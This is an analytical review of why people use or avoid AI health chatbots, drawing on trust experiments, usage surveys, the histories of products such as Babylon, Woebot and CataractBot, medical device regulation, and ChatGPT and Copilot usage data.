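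People's willingness to follow a machine's advice also depends on what it tells them. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI when it told them nothing was wrong. Han's participants likewise worried more about a missed cancer than about a false alarm, particularly when AI was involved. This is a problem for symptom checkers when they advise self-care.

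### Telling a chatbot's replies from a clinician's

People might rate chatbots' replies lower even without a label if those replies were noticeably worse than doctors'. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) tested whether people could tell the two apart. They took ten questions that patients had sent to a doctor and had ChatGPT answer each at about the same length as the doctor's reply. In January 2023 they showed a representative US sample each question with one of the two replies, and they analysed the responses of 392 participants. Participants knew that five replies came from a chatbot and five from a human, and they earned money for identifying the source correctly.

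Participants correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the doctor's, where guessing would give 50%. For individual questions, the figure ranged from 49.0% to 85.7%. All the human replies came from one person. The researchers had also removed ChatGPT's suggestions to consult a doctor, so its usual answers might have been easier to recognise.

This result is compatible with the label effect, because people may dislike the idea of medical advice from AI and still fail to notice when they receive it. Nov and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a chatbot's writing, while Reis and colleagues measured how people reacted when told, truthfully or not, who had written the advice.

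Professionals may be no better at identifying the source of advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level and gave higher ratings to replies they believed an expert had written. That belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that the replies they liked came from an expert.

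Two studies varied both the true author and the author named on the label, so the two effects can be compared. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read replies to messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. On a five-point scale, they were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies that AI had written, but 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI rather than a human.

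*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar online experiment with 142 people, nine in ten of whom were under 35. Participants trusted text written by an LLM slightly more than text written by human professionals (an effect size of 0.14), but they trusted text labelled as AI less than text labelled as human (an effect size of 0.39). A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results.

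The two studies differ on whether people rate AI or human replies higher when both are honestly labelled. At Duke, the advantage of the AI's writing was larger than the disadvantage of its label. Since Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between author and label, an AI reply labelled as AI should score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human. In the online experiment by Sun and colleagues, the honestly labelled human reply scored higher, at 4.01 against 3.87 for the AI reply. This may be because the doctors at Duke wrote as they usually do to patients, and the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. The quality of a chatbot's answer can evidently outweigh the disadvantage of its label if the answer is enough of an improvement on the alternative.

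### Has familiarity reduced the label effect?

The label might matter less now that people have had several years to get used to chatbots. The most useful recent evidence comes from *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026). In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 US adults advice on eggs and cholesterol, chest pain, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility, and attributed it to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

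For the first two topics, participants rated the credibility of advice from the human nurse at 3.53 out of 5, from ChatGPT at 3.21 and from the AI nurse at 3.13. Both AI sources scored significantly lower than the human nurse but did not differ significantly from each other. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source, since advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 and surprising but accurate advice scored 3.12.

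| Study | Data collected | Sample | Disadvantage of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | October–December 2023 | 1,455 people, mostly patients of one US health system | 0.13 points out of 5 for satisfaction |
| Reis and colleagues, UK study | Published in July 2024 | 1,230 UK adults | At least 0.21 standard deviations for reliability |
| Landrum and colleagues | July 2025 | 1,502 US adults | 0.32 to 0.40 points out of 5 for credibility |
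| Sun and colleagues | Published in December 2025 | 142 adults, mostly under 35 | 0.22 points out of 5 for trust |

The table shows no decline. Landrum and colleagues found a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, judging by their published standard errors, which is at least as large as in the UK study. But the studies used different advice, questions and human sources, so they can't establish a trend. Han's experiment follows earlier work more closely, and it still found that people were less willing to use AI than a human provider.

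Landrum and colleagues also found that participants with more experience of generative AI considered all three sources more competent, including the human nurse, than less experienced participants did. The human nurse's lead over the AI nurse was somewhat smaller among experienced users, but this difference could be due to chance. Familiarity may therefore reduce the label effect slightly or not at all. To answer this more firmly, researchers would need to repeat one experiment every year with identical wording.

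The AI nurse scored neither clearly lower nor higher than ChatGPT on credibility. This suggests that people did not avoid dedicated health chatbots because they found them less credible than general-purpose ones. It also suggests that medical specialisation was not a strong attraction, although ChatGPT's fame may have cancelled out an advantage for the specialised system. People who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did, but they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent.

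### How aversion can coexist with heavy use

The aversion to AI in these experiments was mild, which is one reason the results are compatible with about a third of US adults having asked chatbots about their health. At Duke, 78% of the responses to messages labelled as AI expressed satisfaction, against 82% for those labelled as human. Landrum and colleagues found that people rated even the AI sources above the midpoint for competence.

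As a rough calculation, suppose that people use a source if their willingness exceeds some threshold, that willingness follows a bell curve, and that half of people would use the source if it had a doctor's name on it. An effect of this size, lowering everyone's willingness by 0.3 standard deviations, would reduce use from 50% to 38%. Going from the American figure for chatbots (32%) to the German figure for symptom checkers (6.5%) would take a drop of about one standard deviation, more than three times as much. Aversion to machines should also hold back both kinds of chatbot, since ChatGPT is a machine too.

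The experiments also compare chatbots with a doctor or nurse who is available immediately, usually at no stated cost. For someone who has a worrying symptom at two in the morning or can't afford an appointment, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or nothing. A person who would rate a GP at 4.4 and a chatbot at 2.7 for a severe problem, as in the study by Miles and colleagues, may still use the chatbot if the GP's office is closed.

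Answers to another set of questions from Nov and colleagues show how much trust in a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. In their sample, 38.8% agreed that they could trust a chatbot's diagnostic advice about symptoms, and 38.3% agreed that they could trust its treatment advice, but 59.2% agreed that AI chatbots can be a more trustworthy alternative to Google for health questions. At least a fifth of the participants must therefore have agreed with the statement about Google without agreeing that they could trust a chatbot's diagnostic advice.

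People can also use a chatbot as well as see a doctor. In the scenarios Beets and colleagues wrote, people used one after an appointment because they still had questions or wanted a long letter summarised. They already had the doctor's advice, so they gave up little by asking a chatbot, even if they would have chosen the doctor in an experiment that allowed only one.

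## The record of dedicated health chatbots in use

Surveys and experiments mostly ask people to judge a health chatbot they have never used. Companies and health services have offered such chatbots to the public for about a decade, and two of the best known, Babylon and Woebot, have closed. Whether a chatbot closes or survives doesn't prove how much people liked it, because a company can go bankrupt while its service is popular, and a service with few users can last for years if someone else pays for it.

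### Babylon's doctors and its chatbot

Ali Parsa founded Babylon in London in 2013. Its app eventually offered both a symptom-checking chatbot and video appointments with doctors, so the company's customer numbers don't show how many people wanted the chatbot. Kampmann (2024) reports in *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence* that Babylon first tried to sell its service directly to patients in Britain. When that failed, it looked for organisations that would pay on patients' behalf.

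In 2017 Babylon started running GP at Hand, an NHS general practice in London that offered video appointments. The NHS paid the practice a fixed annual sum per patient. GP at Hand had more than 51,000 patients by 2019, according to *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026). Kampmann puts the number at over 96,000 in December 2020, which made Babylon the largest primary care provider in England.

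These people had registered with a doctor's practice, and Babylon advertised it as one, with posters promising that they could "see the doctor NOW". The research company Ipsos MORI evaluated GP at Hand in 2019. Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand ‘not appropriate’, Ipsos Mori review finds* (2019) reports that most patients were satisfied, but only with their access to care. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, quotes the evaluation's conclusion that the practice's success implied "a latent demand for a service of this kind". That is a fair conclusion about quick appointments, but the practice's success is little evidence of demand for the chatbot.

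The best evidence on the chatbot comes from Powell, who reports that 55% of GP at Hand's patients had used it, although they did not think it replaced a consultation. By comparison, only about 7% of Germans had ever tried a symptom checker. GP at Hand's patients already had the app on their phones, and Kampmann describes how the app increasingly prompted them to check their symptoms. Many people will evidently use a symptom checker if it is in front of them when they want medical help.

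Babylon's finances depended on the chatbot reducing appointments. Kampmann puts the average NHS payment at about £155 per patient in 2019–20. A Babylon spokesman told Digital Health that the company received about 40% less than the national average, because the NHS formula pays less for young adults. That implies roughly £93 per patient, close to the £100 that a former employee mentions in Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023). Babylon had to provide all of a patient's GP care for this sum, and its patients saw doctors more often than expected for people so young and healthy. Parsa admitted in 2022 that the company lost money on every patient in the UK.

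In 2020, Wolverhampton's hospital trust agreed to a ten-year deal with Babylon for an app that would connect GP and hospital care and let people monitor their health. People could sign up without changing GP. The app was meant for about 300,000 people, but only 5,000 registered, or under 2%, and the contract ended eight years early (Powell, 2026, *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?*). The app did much more than check symptoms, so the low registration doesn't directly measure demand for a chatbot, but it does show how few people may sign up when a health service announces a new app.

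Babylon's largest losses came from the United States, where insurers paid it a fixed amount per patient and it covered the cost of the patients' care. Most of its $1.1 billion revenue in 2022 came from American contracts, according to Sifted, but Kampmann found that the cost of treatment grew about as fast as the revenue. The company had listed in New York in October 2021, valued at $4.2 billion. A year later its shares were worth 37 cents each, and in September 2023 it filed for bankruptcy. Former employees told Sifted that it had expanded into too many products and countries.

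Babylon's collapse therefore suggests that its chatbot did not replace enough appointments to pay for the doctors, but it is only weak evidence that people disliked the chatbot.

### Woebot and Yara

The psychologist Alison Darcy founded Woebot Health in 2017, and its chatbot appeared on Facebook Messenger the same year. Harvard D3's *Woebot* gives the company's own figure of 1.5 million downloads by September 2023. Many people who download an app open it once or never, so the number of regular users was probably much smaller. Even if every download came from a different American adult, the total would be only about 0.6% of the adult population.

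The company withdrew the app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). In an interview for Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. She did not give low use as a reason. She also said that the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on LLMs. Woebot sent messages that its writers had prepared in advance, while competing chatbots could reply to anything, and the company saw no affordable way to catch up.

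Yara AI, a start-up that offered a therapy chatbot and closed in 2025, is a clearer example of competition from general-purpose chatbots. It had raised less than $1 million and had users in the "low thousands", according to Fortune (2025), while many of the people it hoped to attract relied on general-purpose chatbots. Its founder said he closed it because he could not make it safe enough for people with serious mental health problems.

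### Ada and NHS 111 online

Ada outlasted Babylon and Woebot, and Gallup still used it as an example of a symptom checker in its survey at the end of 2025. Ada also has a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Neither Ada's survival nor Babylon's bankruptcy shows how popular the product was. In Germany, Ada's home market, all symptom checkers together had reached only 6.5% of adults by 2022.

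NHS 111 online, by contrast, gets users through the health service, which pays for it and directs people to it when they look for urgent advice. It therefore needs neither advertising nor a profit on each user. In the British survey by El-Osta and colleagues, 92% of the people who had used any symptom checker had used NHS 111. The survey's bias towards internet users probably affects this share less than it affects the total who had used a symptom checker.

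The NHS had little research to guide its choice of tool. *Digital and online symptom checkers* (2019), a review to inform the planned "digital 111" service, found only 29 relevant publications and little firm evidence. According to Powell, Babylon took part in a pilot to automate the telephone service but did not win the final contract. If it had, its chatbot might have reached far more people without any change in the software.

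### Satisfied users

People who use symptom checkers often like them. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of American users of Isabel, a free website that takes symptoms described in everyday language and returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Of the 304 who answered the relevant questions, 90.1% said it had given them useful information and 91.4% said they would use it again. Fifty-one percent reported a positive effect on their health.

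These figures come only from registered users, who probably made a minority of Isabel's searches. The researchers emailed 4,000 of them and offered $20 to the first 385 who responded, of whom 329 gave usable answers. Isabel had about 12,000 registered users worldwide and handled 200,000 to 300,000 searches a month, so each registered user would have had to make about 20 searches a month to account for them all. Someone who tried Isabel once and found it useless would have had little reason to register.

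The respondents also had more use for a symptom checker than most people. Two-thirds had a chronic condition, and 59.5% said that a doctor had once given them a wrong diagnosis or none at all. Those who said so had seen a doctor an average of 10.4 times in the past year, compared with 4.1 times for the others. They were looking for an explanation their doctors had not found, and a long list of possible diagnoses suits that purpose.

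In the German survey by Kopka and colleagues, which did not recruit only from one product's registered users, 41% of symptom checker users considered the tools useful. Some of the gap between this and the Isabel survey may reflect differences in the tools or the questions asked, but much of it probably arises because the Isabel survey sampled people who had chosen to stay with the product.

*Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* (Wetzel, Preiser and colleagues, 2024) is a diary study in which 48 people recorded their health and any use of the symptom checker Ada every day for six weeks in 2021. All had used Ada before, because the ethics committee did not want the study to create new users. They used it on 264 of 2,016 person-days (13%), or about 5.5 days each.

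A new symptom was one of the strongest predictors of opening Ada. The odds were about six times as high on days when a symptom first appeared, after the researchers accounted for the type of symptom and how healthy people felt. Heart and circulation symptoms had the largest odds ratio of any symptom type, at 8.33. People also checked symptoms for friends and relatives, or tested whether Ada would find illnesses they already knew they had.

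Normal use is probably lower than 13% of days, because each participant received €300 and had to think about their health every day. Use also declined during the study. The odds of use fell by about 3% per day (odds ratio 0.97), which compounds to a fall of about 71% over the 41 days from the first entry to the last. Wetzel and colleagues nevertheless call the effect too small to matter. Some of the early use may have been out of curiosity.

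Although the participants were existing users who kept using Ada, they disagreed about its value. One woke up with neck pain, followed Ada's advice to use heat and stretching, and felt better. Others found the results unlikely or frightening, and some wrote that Ada made their health anxiety worse.

### From a symptom to an answer

A tool can be useful to people who finish a session even if most users quit before the end. Aboueid, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Young Adults’ Perspectives on the Use of Symptom Checkers*, give some idea of where users quit. They interviewed 24 students at a Canadian university and had each of them try either WebMD's or Babylon's symptom checker on a written case of scarlet fever. The students were young, educated and used to searching for health information online, so most of them should have found the tools easy to use.

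The first obstacle is finding the tool. Thirteen of the 24 had not known that symptom checkers existed. Even people who have heard of one must remember it when they fall ill, which may be months later. Healthy people have few reasons to keep an app that is useful mainly for new symptoms, whereas they already use a search engine on their phone for other purposes. Babylon's tool also asked for a full name, email address, country and date of birth. Sifted reports that when Babylon brought its service to Missouri, many patients had no smartphone or one that couldn't run the app, and the company sent staff door to door to sign them up.

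The students took 10 to 15 minutes to complete the exercise, partly because they were thinking aloud. Babylon had designed its first triage tool to take one or two minutes, but its later version asked more questions than WebMD's. Several students thought Google was faster. Some also complained that the questionnaire did not let them enter all their symptoms, including the red bumps in the written case, and concluded that the result could not be accurate.

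Long questionnaires can, however, collect details that users would not think to include. One student said she would have searched only for a fever and a rash, while the symptom checker also asked for her temperature and other details. Shortening the questionnaire would save time but might lose the information that makes the advice better than a search.

The tool may then be too narrow for what the person wants to know. Participants in the Ada diary study wanted it to consider their medicines, side effects, sleep, drinking and existing illnesses, and to suggest home remedies. Students in Canada wanted to ask why a question mattered or what a term meant. A scripted questionnaire can answer such questions only if its developers have written an explanation. A pharmacist would deal with most of these requests in a short conversation.

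The advice is often to see a doctor, which users may have been planning to do anyway. In the Isabel survey, 70% of respondents saw a doctor after using the tool. One diary participant entered a sore throat without a fever and got three possible causes, all with advice to go to the emergency room, which the participant thought was exaggerated. Another spent the day worrying after similar advice, then waited until the next morning because the symptoms had eased.

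Such caution follows from how designers weigh mistakes. If they consider a missed emergency 200 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, expected harm is lowest when the tool sends everyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Among people just above that threshold, about 200 will go unnecessarily for each one who needed to, so the advice can be right for the group and still seem wrong to nearly everyone who receives it. A senior NHS clinician told Kampmann that these chatbots either send people to emergency departments very readily or are dangerous.

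Disclaimers further reduce the value of the answer. Most symptom checkers carry a notice that they do not provide medical advice, to which one Canadian student responded, "then what am I doing? I should just go to the doctor."

These obstacles would reduce use even if nobody distrusted machines. A company could remove some more easily than others. It could replace a fixed questionnaire with an LLM, but it would still have to persuade people to install a separate app for something they rarely need.

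### An LLM chatbot with doctors checking its answers

A hospital can remove several of these obstacles at once, because it knows who its patients are and what treatment they are about to have. Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore did so with CataractBot, an LLM chatbot on WhatsApp for cataract surgery patients and the relatives or friends who accompany them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) analyses 24 weeks of its use. Some of the team work at Microsoft Research and others at the hospital.

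A member of staff enrolled each person, showed them how the chatbot worked and told them to send a trial question. From then on it worked as follows:

- The user types or speaks a question in one of five languages, or taps a suggested one.
- The LLM writes an answer from material that the hospital has approved, in about nine seconds on average, and marks it as unverified.
- A doctor checks answers to medical questions, and a patient coordinator checks those about matters such as appointments. If they approve, the user gets a notice.
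- If they don't, they write a correction, and the chatbot sends the user a new answer that includes it.
- A senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the approved material for future answers.

The staff judged 84.5% of the medical answers and 69.5% of the practical ones accurate and complete. The share of all answers that met this standard rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four, as the surgeon added material. Many of the rejected answers stated only that the chatbot didn't know. The researchers found invented information in only five cases.

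Despite the personal introduction, only 318 of the 550 people enrolled (57.8%) ever sent a message. Interest may have been even lower, since a trial question counted as a message. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that staff explained the chatbot inconsistently and may have entered some phone numbers wrongly. Some people presumably had no questions or asked theirs in person.

Those who did write sent 1,992 messages, about six each. They asked the most questions on the day before surgery, when the most common practical question was the time of the operation. CataractBot could not answer it because it had no access to individual appointments. One person asked when to come to the hospital, got no useful reply, and then tapped nine suggested questions in search of the answer. A general-purpose chatbot could not have answered either, but a hospital's own chatbot could have an advantage if it were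 connected to the hospital's records.

Checking the answers also took the staff 160 minutes on average, and they left a quarter of the practical questions unchecked. Doctors disagreed with one another. The approved material came to give both ten days and two weeks as the time to wait before washing one's hair, and different doctors kept correcting the chatbot to match their own preferences.

In Bangalore, 57.8% of people used a chatbot after staff had set it up for them. This figure can't be compared directly with Rock Health's American figures of 5% for providers' chatbots and 4% for insurers', because most people in that survey had probably never received such an introduction. The Bangalore result suggests that better introductions would raise use considerably, but that many patients would still ignore the chatbot.

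Insurers have also had trouble with the products. Prudential signed a $100 million deal in 2018 to offer Babylon's app in several Asian countries, according to Sifted. Babylon underestimated the work of translating the app, and likely diagnoses also differed by location. A headache and fever that suggest a cold in Britain may mean dengue fever in South East Asia, so the company had to employ many local doctors to enter new information.

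### How intended purpose decides what counts as a medical device

Dedicated health chatbots also face rules that general-purpose ones mostly avoid. In the US, the UK and the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators judge that intent mainly from the maker's advertising, instructions and labels.

Suppose two companies use the same LLM. One sells an app that promises to find the cause of a headache, and the other sells an assistant for any subject. A user asks both about a three-day headache and gets the same reply, with the same risk. Because the first company has stated a medical purpose, its app is a medical device and must meet the rules for one. The second company's assistant normally isn't a device, even if millions of people ask it about headaches, because the company hasn't stated a medical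 purpose.

Each jurisdiction then decides how strictly to regulate the device:

| Jurisdiction | How the rules apply to a chatbot for patients |
|---|---|
| United States | Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt, as is some software that supports professionals' decisions. Software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. |
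| United Kingdom | Makers of the lowest-risk devices (class I) can mostly declare that they meet the rules. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in a higher class and needs an outside assessment. |
| European Union | Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. |

The British rules changed in practice while Babylon's symptom checker was on the market. According to Powell, the company described it as a class I device in 2018. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), updated its guidance in 2020. Under the new guidance, giving lay users an "indicative diagnosis" may be enough to count as direct diagnosis, and the agency moved to reclassify Babylon's products.

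A company with a regulated device must document how it works, collect clinical evidence, keep a quality system and report serious incidents. It may also need a new assessment before making a significant change. These requirements are manageable for a script that rarely changes, but harder to meet for an LLM that its developer replaces every few months. The rules also encourage narrow products, because a company needs evidence for each purpose it claims. Users wanted symptom checkers to cover more, but each addition could require more testing.

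In December 2025 the FDA cleared an app from the company UpDoc that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, according to the law firm Steptoe. UpDoc bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with an LLM that talks to patients. The LLM handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, following a plan from the patient's doctor. Steptoe also reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

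US rules for medical devices that use LLMs remained unsettled in late 2026. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports this approach but wants software that isn't legally a device to stay outside it. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

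### Regulation or weak evidence?

Woebot is the best example for those who think regulation held dedicated chatbots back. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review, but the product never got marketing authorisation. The company also built a version of Woebot with generative AI. Campellone, Eaneff and colleagues, who worked for Woebot Health, tested it in a trial and found that users' experience did not suffer. But the company did not know what the FDA would require before it could sell an LLM chatbot as a treatment. The FDA's discussion paper came out more than a year after the app closed.

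Darcy had an interest in blaming the regulator, but her account is consistent with Aguilar's report that she then kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid FDA oversight.

However, regulation is a poor explanation for low use before ChatGPT. Woebot offered its app to the public for eight years without authorisation. Babylon's symptom checker was in use before the MHRA tightened its guidance. Germans, including those surveyed, could legally download symptom checkers such as Ada. Regulation more plausibly limited how much dedicated chatbots could improve after 2022, when LLMs made a better product possible and general-purpose chatbots could offer it without making a medical claim.

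The other explanation is that chatbot makers had too little evidence to earn support from doctors and health services. Babylon announced in 2018 that its chatbot had outscored GPs on questions from a medical exam. Independent researchers found that the test had used fewer than a third of the exam's questions and only seven doctors, as Powell recounts. The software had three attempts at each question, while the doctors had one. A former head of regulatory affairs at Babylon later said on television that nobody had assessed how well the app worked. The official evaluation of Babylon's GP at Hand service also left out a comprehensive assessment of the symptom checker, according to Pulse's *Babylon GP at Hand evaluation will not determine whether service is ‘safe’*.

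Specific mistakes did further damage. David Watkins, a cancer specialist, posted a video in which he told the chatbot that a 66-year-old woman had a painful lump in her breast. It asked whether she was pregnant or breastfeeding, then listed osteoporosis among the most likely causes and did not suggest breast cancer. A doctor who saw that video would be unlikely to recommend the app.

Woebot had more research behind it than its rivals. Woebot Health claimed 18 trials, although these ranged from quick pilots to full randomised trials. Woebot still didn't become far more popular than its rivals, which suggests that a shortage of studies wasn't what kept the public away. General-purpose chatbots then spread without any trials showing that they were safe for health questions, so most people evidently don't wait for such evidence.

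Weak evidence probably mattered more to the organisations that could have offered patients a chatbot. A health service or insurer has to justify its choice, and a doctor may be blamed for a bad recommendation. Without their support, a company had to attract users individually. That support seems to have increased use a great deal, judging by NHS 111 online and by how many GP at Hand patients used the symptom checker included with their GP service.

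The two explanations also overlap, because much of what a regulator requires is evidence. Darcy described the expense of satisfying the FDA, and a large part of that would have gone to proving that Woebot worked. An easier approval process would have let the company sell Woebot sooner, but it would not have given cautious doctors more reason to recommend it.

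## What users of general-purpose chatbots do and why

OpenAI came close to directly testing whether people want a separate place for health questions when it gave a small group of ChatGPT users a dedicated health space inside the app in January 2026. Over 70% of their health conversations took place outside that space, and in July the company changed the feature so that people no longer had to go there.

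### A separate health space inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the original version of ChatGPT Health. Users opened it from the sidebar and could connect wellness apps and, in the US, their medical records, so that ChatGPT could refer to their test results. It kept its files and memories separate from the rest of ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not train its models on conversations held there. If someone began a health conversation in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT suggested moving it to the health space for the extra protection.

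The 70% figure comes from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the release to US adults on 23 July. OpenAI had noticed that health questions often came up in the middle of other conversations and concluded that moving to a separate space "added an unnecessary step". Users can now let ChatGPT use their connected data in any chat, and by default it asks permission first.

The likeliest explanation for this result is convenience, because even switching to the space with one tap requires someone to stop and think of their question as a health question. OpenAI gives the example of a person who is looking for recipes and wants ChatGPT to take a food allergy into account. Several common explanations for the low use of dedicated chatbots can't account for the result. The early users presumably knew that the space existed, since OpenAI had invited people to join a waitlist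 for it, and they did not need to install another app or create another account. Distrust of machines, or of OpenAI, would have put them off ordinary chats as well.

If OpenAI counted every recipe request that mentioned an allergy, much of the 70% may be conversations that no symptom checker would have attracted. OpenAI did not break the figure down by subject, so people with chest pain, for example, may have used the health space much more often than people planning dinner. It also counted conversations rather than people, which gives heavy users more weight.

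The result is weaker evidence about other companies' products. Using another company's app takes more effort than opening a sidebar, so inconvenience should put off even more users. But another company could also offer a better reason to switch, such as an appointment with a doctor. People who stayed in ordinary ChatGPT chats went without their connected data but could still get an answer from the same company's chatbot. They might have made the effort to switch for a clearly better tool.

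The early users were also probably keener on the health feature than most people, because they had joined a waitlist for it. That makes the 70% more striking, although some may have opened the space only out of curiosity. OpenAI published the figure itself to explain a change that lets people use their medical data throughout its main product.

### How many people ask, and how often

More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so each week. These figures imply that the average person who asked in a given week did so on about 1.4 days (40 million × 7 ÷ 200 million).

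For the broader category of "health and wellness", OpenAI reported more than 230 million weekly users in January and more than 300 million in July. In the company's own survey, three in five US adults said they had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. That figure is probably too high, since KFF found only 32% for the whole of the past year.

Researchers outside OpenAI have started to collect ChatGPT conversations from volunteers. The largest project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, covers 65,689 US adults who joined a research panel. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. Neither sample is representative of the countries it covers, but both record what people typed, so they don't rely on people's memories.

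| Source | Data | Share about health |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages worldwide, reported in January 2026 | More than 5% of messages |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million US conversations, July 2025 to June 2026 | 10.2% of conversations by main subject; 22% on a wider count that includes emotional support |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations, December 2022 to February 2026 | From 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil |

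OpenAI's share may be lower than the Rutgers one partly because OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations. A long writing or programming session contains many messages, while a health question may take only one. The two Rutgers figures differ because one counts only conversations whose main subject was health, whereas the other counts any conversation that a classifier identified as about health.

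Health was still the largest of the 28 subjects in the Rutgers data on the narrower count, but only 49% of participants had at least one conversation in which it was the main or a secondary subject. All of them used ChatGPT, so having access to a chatbot doesn't lead everyone to ask it about their health.

### Questions at night

OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm local time. It presents this as a sign that people use ChatGPT because clinics are closed.

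OpenAI's 70% should be compared with the share of time that clinics are closed. A clinic open from 8 to 5 on weekdays is closed for 123 of the week's 168 hours, so 73% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours if people asked at a constant rate. People ask little while they sleep, so waking hours are a fairer baseline. For someone awake from 7am to 11pm, 60% of waking hours fall outside clinic hours, which is not far below 70%. If OpenAI counted 8 to 5 on weekends as clinic hours too, the baseline falls to 44%, much further below OpenAI's figure.

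A better test is to compare health with other subjects at the same hour. In the Rutgers data, health accounts for about one in eight conversations around 5 and 6 in the morning and one in ten over the whole day. Part of this increase may be because people ask fewer questions about work at that hour, which raises the share of everything else.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, point out that clinics are closed then, but also that people have more time to reflect in the evening and that negative moods tend to peak then. Being available at night is an advantage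 over a doctor, but symptom checkers have it too.

### What people ask about

In over 40% of the Copilot health conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed, users asked for general information, such as how a treatment works or what causes a disease. Nearly one in five conversations concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone close to them. The rest included fitness plans, paperwork, exam preparation and finding a clinic. To sort the conversations, the researchers removed personal details, had an LLM summarise each conversation, and assigned it to one of 12 categories.

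Even within the category for symptoms, only 33% of conversations were about new symptoms and 15% about recurring ones. In others, users asked what test results meant or what side effects a medicine had. The category made up less than a fifth of health conversations, so new and recurring symptoms accounted for less than a tenth of them, and a symptom checker can't help with most of the rest.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because people may phrase a personal worry as a general question. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it. Microsoft's data also came from a single January, when New Year's resolutions could have increased questions about fitness.

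Still, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar mix when they applied the same categories to their dataset of ChatGPT histories. Symptom questions made up 15% to 18% of health conversations in the four countries, and general information 28% to 49%. Other subjects varied more. Emotional wellbeing made up 17% of health conversations in Brazil but 2% in Nigeria, while fitness and lifestyle coaching reached 17% in India and 18% in Pakistan.

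Symptom questions appear more common in surveys than in chat logs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 25% of US adults said they used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms, which is about three-quarters of everyone who used them for health. The results can differ because the survey counts people and the logs count conversations. Most people who use chatbots for health ask about a symptom at some point, but most of their health conversations are about something else. Those other conversations may make people familiar enough with a chatbot to consult it when a symptom appears, whereas they get no such practice with a symptom checker.

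People also ask about other people's health. One in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. In the Rutgers data, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. In Nigeria, women asked about a dependant in 11% of their health conversations and men in 1%, but in India both did so in 3%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare.

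Use also varied by device. Copilot users asked more of their personal questions on phones, and did more academic work and paperwork on computers. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), an earlier analysis of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, found that health was the most common subject on phones. A person who already has a chatbot on their phone can ask about a rash as soon as they notice it.

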